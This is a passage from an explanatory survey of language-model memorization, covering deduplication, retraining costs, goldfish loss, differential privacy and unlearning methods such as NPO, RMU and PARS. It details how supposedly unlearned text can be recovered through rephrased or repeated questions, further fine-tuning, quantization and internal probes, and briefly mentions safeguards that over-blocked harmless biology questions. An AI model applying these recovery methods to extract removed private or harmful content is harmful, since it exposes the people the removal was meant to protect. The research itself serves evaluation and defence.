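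Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, helped explain why the effect was so large. They counted how often models with up to 1.5 billion weights reproduced text that occurred different numbers of times in the training data. A sequence that occurred ten times came out about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, rather than ten times as often. Removing the extra copies therefore reduces reproduction much more than their number suggests. Larger models reproduced more text at every level of repetition.

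Carlini and colleagues also found that larger models memorize more, and they checked that these models were not just better at guessing. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that was trained on them.

Exact deduplication cut the share of sequences memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% among those that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original C4 dataset, but it did not help with those that appeared more than about 100 times. The researchers suspected that the deduplication programs had missed some copies, since what counts as a duplicate depends on the definition used.

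### Why famous passages survive

Deduplication has since become standard practice, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work. But a famous passage is hard to reduce to one copy. It may appear in several editions of the book, with different spelling or punctuation, and in reviews, student essays and collections of quotations. Deduplicating whole documents leaves all of these in place. A search for identical 50-token runs misses short quotations. It can also miss long ones with small changes, such as two copies of a 100-token passage that differ by two tokens near the middle.

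These altered copies still help a model memorize the original. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured the size of this effect by adding artificial 100-token passages, along with altered versions of them, to the training data of four small models. They then used a statistical test to see how clearly each model showed signs of having trained on the original passage, and calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same result.

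| Change to the copy | Effect compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by another model | 0.13–0.34 |

Ten copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore have about the same effect on memorization as six exact copies. Paraphrases had less effect, and those that kept more of the original wording had more effect than the others. This suggests that the models mainly memorized shared tokens rather than shared meaning, though larger models might behave differently.

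Shilov and colleagues then looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens that its creators had already deduplicated by document. They chose 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each also had about 4,000 altered copies that differed from it by no more than 14 edits. Removing every copy that shared a 50-token run with the original would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits.

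These sequences are not typical, because the researchers chose heavily repeated text. Some of it came from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes. But near copies are common in other collections. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) reported in *Mosaic Memory* that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in the Pile, the training data for GPT-Neo, had at least one near copy with no more than four tokens changed.

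A developer could remove shorter matches, but this would also remove more of the useful text. Lee and colleagues point out that a quotation's attribution is often repeated along with it. A program might delete the attribution and leave the quotation, so the model would learn the words without learning who wrote them.

Deduplication does little to protect a secret that appears only once in the training data. Lee and colleagues say that passwords and medical records should never be in that data.

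How well a model memorizes a passage also depends on the total amount of training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserted the same passages the same number of times. The models trained on more data memorized the passages less well. Models with 8 billion weights needed fewer copies to memorize a passage than models with 1 billion.

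Memorization also depended on when the passages appeared in training. The finished model had not memorized passages that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text early in training, which could help when a developer wants the model to learn from the text but not recite it. Deleting text the developer doesn't need is safer, especially since the timing experiment used only the smaller models.

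### Deleting a passage and training again

Deduplication leaves at least one copy of a passage in the data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when a developer deletes them all:

1. The researchers trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did this for 151,598 sequences.
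3. They deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. The models still produced about 1% of the sequences.

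The researchers took a random sample of the sequences that survived and found near copies of every one in the original data, so the models do not seem to have composed these passages independently. With the strictest filter, most of what remained was predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with 210 billion tokens of training data. They removed all exact occurrences of 1,000 sequences that an earlier model had memorized, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the memorized sequences they found were software licences or standard website text. The Apache licence, for example, appears in many files with different years and copyright holders, so deleting one exact version leaves the others in the training data.

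Both experiments started with text that a model had already memorized, which is the text most likely to have many near copies. The model also had to reproduce only 25 tokens, half the usual length, so more of the matches could be lucky guesses. For these reasons, the figures don't mean that a model could reproduce 40% or 74% of a novel deleted from its training data. A private diary that appears in one document has no near copies, so deleting it should work much better.

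A small change to a copied text can hide it from an exact-string search, whether the search covers training data or output. Missing copies can be worse in training data, because an output filter that misses a near copy lets through an altered version, while a data filter that misses several can leave the model able to produce the original exactly. If ten copies each have a different misspelled word, each of those words is spelled correctly in the other nine copies, so the model can learn the correct version.

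Facts are even harder to delete by matching strings. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many differently worded biographies of invented people, and the models could supply personal details in response to new questions. Given only a person's name, the larger model did better after training on many paraphrases than on many identical copies. A developer who wants to remove a fact therefore has to find every document that states it, however it is worded.

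### What retraining costs

Fully retraining a model without the documents that contain a passage is the reference standard for removing it, because those documents have no influence on the new weights. Researchers compare approximate unlearning, which changes an existing model, with this standard. But the experiments above show that a properly retrained model can still produce the passage, so a model's ability to complete it doesn't prove that the developer kept the deleted documents in the training data.

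A rough calculation shows why developers rarely retrain a large model to remove one text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The initial training would take a chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second about 25 million hours, or 16,000 such chips working together a little over two months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $50 million, not including staff, failed runs or the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. The leading models of 2026 probably cost considerably more, but their developers generally don't publish the numbers needed for the same calculation.

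Leaving the passage out of the next model is much cheaper, because the developer was going to train that model anyway and mainly pays extra to find and delete the text. However, the passage stays in the current model until its replacement is ready.

Sharded training, often called SISA, achieves exact removal with less computation than retraining the whole system. The developer divides the training data into parts, or shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To remove a document, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model, since the others never trained on it. Saving versions of each model during training can reduce the computation further, because the developer can restart from the last version saved before the model trained on the document.

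With 20 equal shards, removing a document costs at most about a twentieth as much as full retraining. But this works only if the text is in one shard. If ten copies are spread at random, they will fall in about eight of the 20 shards on average:

20 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 8

A hundred copies of a famous passage will land in nearly all 20 shards, so sharding saves the developer almost no retraining when removing it. Sharding also makes the models weaker, because each one learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the system has to run all 20 to produce an answer. It is therefore a poor fit for large language models, which depend on learning from a great deal of text together.

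### Skipping tokens during training

A developer can also leave a passage in the training data but keep the model from learning every word of it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, do this by changing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Normally, the loss covers every token in a passage. The goldfish loss leaves some out:

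loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(token i | earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

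In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model has memorized a passage so well that it gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%, which means it reproduces 256 tokens without an error 77% of the time. If training skips every third token and the model guesses each skipped token with a probability of 95%, that chance falls to about 1%. For a 16-token passage, it falls only from 98% to 75%. The method therefore protects a page of a novel much better than a short password.

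Training has to skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model will eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash of the 13 preceding tokens to decide whether to skip the next one, so training skips the same tokens in every document that contains the same wording.

"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" tests the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation during training. In a deliberately extreme test, Llama 2 7B was trained for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them with ordinary training, but none when the goldfish loss skipped a quarter of the tokens. In a more realistic test, a smaller model saw 2,000 articles 50 times each among 20 billion tokens of other text. With the goldfish loss, it was mostly no better at reproducing the articles than a model that had not trained on them.

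Later tests support these results in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion weights and scored how closely their output matched the original passages, with 1 as a perfect match. After training on each passage 128 times, the largest ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), the goldfish loss reduced exact copying in models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights to about the level for text left out of the experiment's training data. The goldfish loss can't remove what a model has already learned, and copying by the largest model still rose slightly, probably because it had memorized some of the skipped tokens before the experiment.

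The main drawback is extra training. If training skips a quarter of the tokens, the model needs about a third more text to learn from the same number. Hans and colleagues found that a goldfish model fell behind an ordinary one at first, but predicted new text about as well once both had learned from the same number of tokens. They found no consistent drop in scores on standard tests of ability.

Goldfish training also leaves most of a passage's influence in the weights. Statistical tests could still detect that a goldfish model had trained on a text, with only slightly lower accuracy. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants to prevent long copies, but not to one who has promised to remove the text.

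Near copies are a problem here too. Changing one token changes the hash for each of the next 13 positions, so two versions of a passage can have different gaps. Liu and colleagues showed why this could matter. They trained models on many damaged versions of a text, each with different tokens replaced at random, and even a model with half a billion weights could then write out the original. They designed the data to produce this result and did not use the goldfish loss, so the experiment does not show how often it would happen in ordinary training. It suggests that developers should combine the method with thorough deduplication.

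### Differentially private training

*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of several ways to reduce memorization, including stopping training early, in which only differential privacy gave a formal guarantee. The guarantee compares training with and without a single example. For any set of possible results,

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

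The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference a single example can make to the trained model. Training ensures this by limiting how much each example can change the weights at each step, then adding random noise to hide the remaining effect.

Differential privacy's guarantee weakens quickly when text is repeated. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, one example can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. But ten copies of the same passage count as ten examples, which raises the limit to e^10, or about 22,000 times. Carlini and colleagues therefore describe differential privacy as ineffective for heavily duplicated text. Like deduplication, it has difficulty with famous passages because someone first has to decide which documents count as copies.

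Differentially private training also takes a lot of computation, and the noise makes the model learn less from the same data. Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights released in 2025, was trained this way from the start and performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Hans and colleagues note that a developer can limit the loss in performance by training first on text with nothing sensitive in it and using the private method only afterwards. A hospital could do this when adapting a general model to its own records, but the private training would not remove anything the general model had already memorized.

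### Text the model reads while answering

Deduplication, data removal and retraining don't affect text that reaches the model after training. Many chatbots search the web or read uploaded files and add the text to the prompt. A model can copy from its prompt without having memorized the text, so a model that never trained on a newspaper's articles can still reproduce one that appears in its prompt.

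To prevent this, a developer has to control what the system retrieves, how much of it goes into the prompt, or what appears in the answer. Checking the answer is easier for retrieved text than for memorized text, because the system can compare the answer directly with the document it retrieved, without an index of everything the model might have learned.

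## Does unlearning remove text from the weights or hide it?

Retraining a large model from scratch to remove one passage can cost tens of millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same result by adjusting the finished weights. This approach, called unlearning, usually takes only a short extra round of training. Afterwards the model often stops producing the text. The text may be gone from the weights, or the model may only have become unlikely to output it.

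### The retrained model as the standard

Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R everything else in D. Training involves some chance, so two models trained on R will differ slightly. Yoon and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning in terms of probabilities. A procedure is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as models trained from scratch on R:

distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(R)

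Sharded training can meet this standard, but it suits large language models badly. Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be within some chosen distance of each other. One version uses the same kind of limit as differential privacy. For any set of possible results,

P(result after unlearning) ≤ e^ε × P(result after retraining) + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The results can be the weights themselves or the model's answers to a set of prompts. Comparing answers is much easier, but it covers only the prompts that somebody thought to include.

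A retrained model may still output facts from a deleted document because it learned them from other documents in R, or it may output a made-up answer. A very low score on the forgotten material can therefore be a bad sign. A retrained model prompted to continue a deleted news article will get some ordinary words right, so a model that refuses, and gets none right, is further from the standard.

### How the main methods change the weights

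Ordinary training lowers the loss, which for each token is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct one. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set. If L(x) is the loss on an example and n_F is the number of examples in F, training minimizes

L_GA = −(1/n_F) × Σ L(x), for x in F

The minus sign means that training makes the forgotten text less probable. Nothing in the formula protects the rest of what the model knows. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on a retain set, which is a sample of n_R examples that the model should keep:

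L_GD = −(1/n_F) × Σ L(x), for x in F + (1/n_R) × Σ L(x), for x in the retain set

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, compares the model with its original version as training proceeds:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (P(x)/P_original(x))^β)

P(x) is the probability that the current model gives to the text, and β controls how soon the pressure to reduce it fades. Suppose that the forget set is a single token, that the original model gave it a probability of 90%, and that β is 1:

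| Probability of the token | Gradient ascent loss | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | 1.39 |
| 10% | −2.30 | 0.21 |
| 1% | −4.61 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.002 |

Every tenfold drop in a token's probability lowers the gradient ascent loss by another 2.3, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the token has become unlikely, which can wreck the model. The NPO loss levels off near zero as the token becomes unlikely, so training almost stops lowering its probability. With a very small β, NPO behaves much like gradient ascent.

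The retain set in gradient difference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the probability of a forgotten token falls from 1% to 0.1%, the loss drops by 2.3, which is enough to cancel the penalty for a retained token whose probability falls from 90% to 9%.

The arithmetic also shows how training could hide a passage without removing it. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, and so writes out the whole passage about 60% of the time. If training lowers the probability of just one token to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 0.06%, though the model can still supply the other 49 tokens. Real unlearning changes the probabilities of many tokens at once. But these losses measure only how probable the text is, so a low loss does not show how much of the passage is left in the model.

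Some methods train the model to do something other than recite the text. One, called preference optimization, trains it to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. AltPO penalizes the original answer and rewards a plausible alternative. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal state on text like the forget set, while trying to preserve it on other text.

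### Suppression, editing and refusal

Yoon and colleagues argue that most of these methods should not be called unlearning at all, because they do not aim to match a retrained model. They sort them by what they are for:

| Aim | Example | Proposed name |
|---|---|---|
| Make certain outputs less probable | Gradient ascent, NPO | Suppression |
| Make the model unreliable on certain inputs | RMU | Obfuscation |
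| Replace one fact with another | Training on altered facts | Editing |
| Make the model decline | Training on "I don't know" | Refusal |
| Control the output and leave the weights alone | Filters, added instructions | Inference-time intervention |

Whatever its aim, NPO might in principle produce a model very similar to a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should test this directly, and that many don't. TOFU, a widely used benchmark of invented author biographies, comes with a retrained model for comparison. Several later papers used the benchmark without that model and checked only that the unlearned model no longer gave the original answers, a test that a model refusing every question would also pass.

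Yoon and colleagues' best example is a developer who trains a model on mathematical solutions copied from another company's model without permission, and later has to unlearn them. The model may stop reciting the solutions but remain better at mathematics because of them. By the strict definition, it should lose that improvement too if a model retrained without the solutions would not have it. Yoon and colleagues accept this uncomfortable result. They also cite experiments in which unlearning often failed to remove behaviour caused by poisoned training data.

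They accept that keeping a model from answering is often enough when the developer only wants to control its output. So part of the dispute is about what "unlearning" means. But the definition affects which tests people run, because a developer who has promised to delete data needs a different test from one who has promised not to display it.

### An early comparison with filters

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, compared unlearning with a filter. They trained Meta's Llama 2 7B chatbot on CNN articles until it had memorized some of them, then chose 1,000 articles to block. They gave the model the opening of each article and compared its continuation with the real one, using eight measures of similarity. They also asked factual questions about the articles, since copyright does not protect facts and the model should ideally keep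 them.

The main result is each method's win rate, the share of comparisons in which its output is less like an article than another method's output. Each comparison uses a random article, one of the eight measures and the other method chosen at random.

| Method | Win rate | Facts from blocked articles | Facts from other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 |
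| Instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| Preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 |

The score for facts, out of 100, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. MemFree, the n-gram filter, did only slightly better than no treatment, because its small changes leave copied text similar to the original.

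The 66.2% win rate measures how often preference optimization beat the other methods in the comparison, not the share of copying it stopped. It depends on which methods were compared, and a method could win most of its contests while still copying a good deal. Preference optimization, the winner, trains the model to say "I don't know". That answer resembles no news article, so it scores very well when similarity is penalized. This is a form of refusal training, and its success is no evidence that the articles were removed from the weights.

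Unlearning should cause some loss of facts on the blocked articles, because a model retrained without them would not know facts that appeared only there. The drop from 40.6 to 24.7 on the other articles is damage, because unlearning was not meant to remove those. The size of that drop is partly due to the choice of settings. For each unlearning method, Wei, Shi and colleagues picked the settings that reduced copying most while keeping more than 40% of the original scores for facts. Gentler settings would probably have kept more facts but stopped less copying.

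The experiment also used an old model, Llama 2 from 2023, and left NPO out of the comparison. More recent work still finds serious side effects. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers in up to 98.7% of test cases that the original model could answer. That is the worst result from tests meant to expose gaps, so it is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would notice a problem.

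### Two hundred fictional authors

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compares methods that change the weights with methods that change only the input. It uses TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, whom the model can't have read about anywhere else. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

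Four of the six methods change the weights: NPO, SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO), AltPO and RMU. The other two leave the weights unchanged. ICUL adds examples to the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question, and SPUL adds a short learned sequence to the input.

The standard score on TOFU, Forget Quality, is based on a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one trained only on the authors to be kept. A score near 1 means the test found no difference between the two models. For the two-author version, the researchers then asked the four models with changed weights the same 40 questions in eight styles, such as hypotheticals, role-play and appeals to authority. A second model reworded the questions that failed, and a third judged whether each response revealed the original answer.

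| Method | Forget Quality, two authors | Forget Quality, 20 authors | Answers judged to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a blog post about the study, describes how information can look forgotten and still be recovered. Only three of the six methods got the near-perfect scores, and the leakage figures cover only the four that change the weights. The methods that change only the input did worse on Forget Quality, especially when there were more authors to forget, so the researchers did not test them with the harder questions.

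A model can score 0.999 on Forget Quality and still leak three-quarters of the time because the metric compares the probabilities the model gives to correct and incorrect answers and doesn't measure what it writes. The test is also weak with only 40 questions, since at the usual 5% significance level it detects a difference only if the two distributions are about 30 percentage points apart somewhere. With 400 questions, covering 20 authors, a gap of about ten points is enough. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO still scored above 0.94, so the small sample does not fully explain the high scores.

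Direct requests for a factual answer produced leakage rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, so elaborate tricks don't explain the leakage either. Multiple-choice questions had the lowest rates, from 45% to 70%.

The leakage figures also have problems. A person checked the judging model's verdicts on ten answers and found seven correct. In one case, the judging model counted an answer as a leak even though SimNPO's model had made up the jobs of an author's parents, giving architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer. A model that had never been trained on text about the author would probably have made something up too.

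Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In the study's main example, the SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose surname is a strong hint. But guessing can't explain every case, because after NPO the model reproduced a 27-word sentence about another author's parents word for word.

Judging how much NPO removed requires the leakage rate of a model that never trained on the two authors. If that model scored 20% on the same questions, NPO would have removed only about a fifth of the removable leakage. If it scored 60%, NPO would have removed more than half. Gupta and colleagues used a retrained model for Forget Quality but do not report one for the harder questioning. Their results are therefore good evidence that some text survives unlearning, but much weaker evidence of how much survives.

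They also translated the questions into seven other languages, and only 2.95% of the answers leaked. That figure comes from a different measure, which counts words shared with the original answer. A correct answer in Arabic or Japanese would share almost no words with the English original, so the measure could miss it.

Real people are harder to unlearn than fictional ones, because a model usually knows other facts connected with them. Rongzhe Wei, Peizhi Niu and colleagues (2025), in a different paper whose main title is also *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, warn that a removed fact can still be inferred from related facts the model keeps.

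### Asking more than once

Many unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which can miss text that appears when the model samples among likely tokens. A model that gives the forgotten answer 2% of the time may pass such a test, but someone who asks 64 times has a 73% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, in *Leak@k*, tested unlearned models on several benchmarks and found that supposedly forgotten information kept reappearing in sampled answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports much higher leakage across many sampled answers than in ordinary output. On the TOFU benchmark, the unlearning method NPO reduced the leakage score for ordinary output from 26.7 to 18.6. Across 64 sampled answers, the score was 84.3 before unlearning and 75.9 after it.

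Some of those hits will be luck, since 64 guesses at an author's sex or home country will usually include the right one. A retrained model would again be the proper comparison. But this result doesn't require changing the model or wording a question cleverly.

### Training the model a little more

If unlearning only suppresses a text, a little further training may bring it back, which is called relearning. Similarly, fine-tuning on some novels brought back long passages of other books.

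The simplest test, which is easy to misread, trains the model on part of the forget set and checks whether the rest returns. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* includes such a test on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. The score measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original article. The original model scored 56.3. Unlearning with SimNPO reduced this to 13.9, but after 75 steps of training on a small part of the forget set, the score rose to 78.9. That is well above the original model's score, so the model must have learned some of the text during the test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues more generally that a test should put as little new information into the model as possible.

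A cleaner test uses facts that cannot be worked out from one another. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 2024 test of this kind by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others. Accuracy on these others returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The further training did not contain the answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

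Yoon, Hong and colleagues went further and left out the forget set altogether. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), they made a model forget ten TOFU authors and checked whether it could still give their full names. They then tried two kinds of further training:

- One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. These examples often included the forgotten names.
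- The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. It did not mention the forgotten authors.

Training on similarly worded questions about other people consistently brought back more of the names than training on examples that contained them, which is the opposite of what one would expect. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a small number of updates on the similarly worded questions brought forgotten names back, while training on the same authors restored nothing. An answer counted as a success only if it gave the exact full name, so lucky guesses are very unlikely.

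The result suggests that unlearning had partly taught the model not to answer a particular form of question. After it was trained to answer that form again, the model could still produce the names. An earlier benchmark study had concluded that text on the same subject was the main cause of relearning, but it trained the models for more steps on that text. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set, most of the difference disappeared. In one test about Harry Potter, meaningless Lorem ipsum filler restored about as much of the unlearned material as text about the books did.

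In most of these tests, researchers add the text by fine-tuning shortly before they try to remove it. Deeb and Roger warn in their abstract that this may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for information a model learned during its main training. Text learned from the web during that training could be harder to remove than an invented biography added by recent fine-tuning.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

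Unlearned text can also return without further training, when the model is quantized. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group.

Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4, so quantization erases the change. Unlearning often moves the weights only slightly, because larger changes would damage the rest of the model. Rounding can therefore take the model most of the way back to its original state.

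*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent appeared to survive quantization only because it had made the model useless.

These results are from 2024 and may not hold for every newer method. People quantize models for ordinary reasons, so a company might test the full-precision model, find that it no longer produces the text, and then release a quantized version that does.

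### Reading the model's internal state

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its last stage can discard facts that earlier layers still contain. For example, if a fact's only effect is to add the same amount to every token's score, the probabilities don't change. Scores of 3 and 1 for two tokens give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 5 and 3.

To look for such facts, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains a small program, called a probe, to turn the model's internal state at one layer into words. It trains the probe on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tests it on the remaining 20%. One question from MUSE-News is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe at least four-fifths of the way through the network still read out the correct year, 2005.

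The pattern was similar for longer text. NPO and several other methods nearly eliminated copying of the news articles, but probes still recovered much of the wording from earlier layers. For code, *Suppression is not Deletion* reports that probes could still distinguish outdated from current uses of a programming library after unlearning. This result is weaker because telling two options apart takes less information than writing out a text.

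Probes can also mislead. They train on questions and answers from the forget set, so some of what a probe produces may come from its own training. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* compares unlearned models with the original, but a model that had never seen the articles would better show what the probe adds. The evidence is stronger when the methods are considered together, because relearning, quantization and probes have different weaknesses but all show more left in the model than its ordinary answers suggest. In November 2026, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about dangerous knowledge, according to 凤凰网.

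### Methods built to resist recovery

If relearning works because suppression is shallow, a developer could try to make the suppression deeper. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimization, trains the model so that the text stays improbable even after small changes to the weights, in the direction most likely to bring it back. The researchers behind *Do LLMs Really Forget?* propose another method, PARS, which works against probes:

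1. Probes at several layers learn to extract the forgotten text.
2. Training changes the model so that the probes do worse, while it also lowers the probability of the text and protects the retain set.
3. The probes train again on the changed model, and the process repeats.

The full objective is

L_forget + α × L_retain − β × (average loss of the best probes)

where α and β set the balance between the aims. The minus sign rewards changes that make the probes fail. The results on MUSE-News were:

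| Method | Copying before relearning | Copying after relearning | Facts from retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 41.7 |

SAM is meant to resist relearning, but it did almost no better than plain NPO in this test. PARS did clearly better. The paper reports a 61% advantage for PARS over SAM, but the scores in its table work out to a reduction of about 35%. All three methods also lowered the model's score on facts from articles it was supposed to keep by about a quarter.

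PARS's score of 26.8 after relearning might be a failure or a near success. Relearning used part of the forget set, so even a model retrained without that set would have learned some of the text at this stage. Without that model's score, nobody can tell how much of the 26.8 came from memorization that survived unlearning.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues suggest a simpler defence. Before unlearning, they rewrite the forget set in many forms, so that the model can't meet the training objective just by refusing one form of question. This reduced relearning, made forgetting faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Deduplication has a similar limitation, since a system that handles only one wording of a text misses the others.

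A defence should also be tested against attempts to recover text that its designers did not plan for. PARS trains against one kind of probe and also resists relearning better, which is encouraging. But its tests use models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and larger models memorize more.

### Does recovery matter if users cannot train the model?

Most people use chatbots through a website or an app, so they can't fine-tune the weights, quantize them or attach a probe. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) points out that recovery by further training requires access to either the weights or a fine-tuning service. A company that offers neither could reasonably argue that what a laboratory can recover doesn't matter.

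This is a good answer to much of the evidence from relearning, quantization and probes, but not to the evidence from ordinary use. In the TOFU experiments, supposedly forgotten answers came back when people rephrased or repeated the question, which any user can do. The company can limit the number of attempts or add an output filter, but then it isn't relying on unlearning alone.

The company may also bring the text back by accident when it fine-tunes the model or releases a quantized version, as developers regularly do. Suppose it uses unlearning on certain people's addresses, then trains the model on thousands of similarly worded questions about business addresses. The experiments on relearning suggest that the private addresses could return, even though none appeared in the new data. No public case shows this happening in a commercial product, and refusal training in the same update might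 prevent it. To find out, the company would have to repeat its unlearning tests on every new version.

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* shows that unlearning can also expose the removed text to reconstruction and make it easier to tell that the text was in the training data. Someone who has both the old and new versions of a model can look for places where the answers differ. This is a particular risk for open-weight models, because people who downloaded the old version can keep it.

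If the company has promised to remove the text itself, it needs evidence about the weights, regardless of any limits on what users can do. Full retraining is usually too expensive even as a test. Yoon and colleagues suggest cheaper comparisons, such as a smaller model trained with and without the forget set, or a saved version from before the model first saw it. A saved version is especially useful for text added during fine-tuning, because the company can repeat just that stage without the text. It can then test the unlearned and retrained models with the same questions, repeated sampling, relearning and quantization. If the unlearned model produces much more of the text than the retrained one, some of it was still in the weights.

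## Do the same fixes work for harmful content?

Harmful content usually has no original version for a filter to match or a developer to delete. People can write an abusive message in many ways, often without offensive words, and they can explain a dangerous laboratory procedure in any language or spread it over several answers.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful, and that decision can change. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% because the safeguards were stopping too many harmless questions. It still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). While the text of a novel doesn't change with the developer's policy, a rule about dangerous biology depends on how many students and researchers the developer is willing to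 turn away.

### Why word lists fail in both directions

A list of slurs misses a threat made entirely of ordinary words, and it blocks a news report that quotes a slur or a message from someone asking how to respond to one. Copilot's word list likewise blocked harmless uses of "man" and "woman". Even with a technical term like "virus", only the context shows whether it belongs to virology or computer security, as Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

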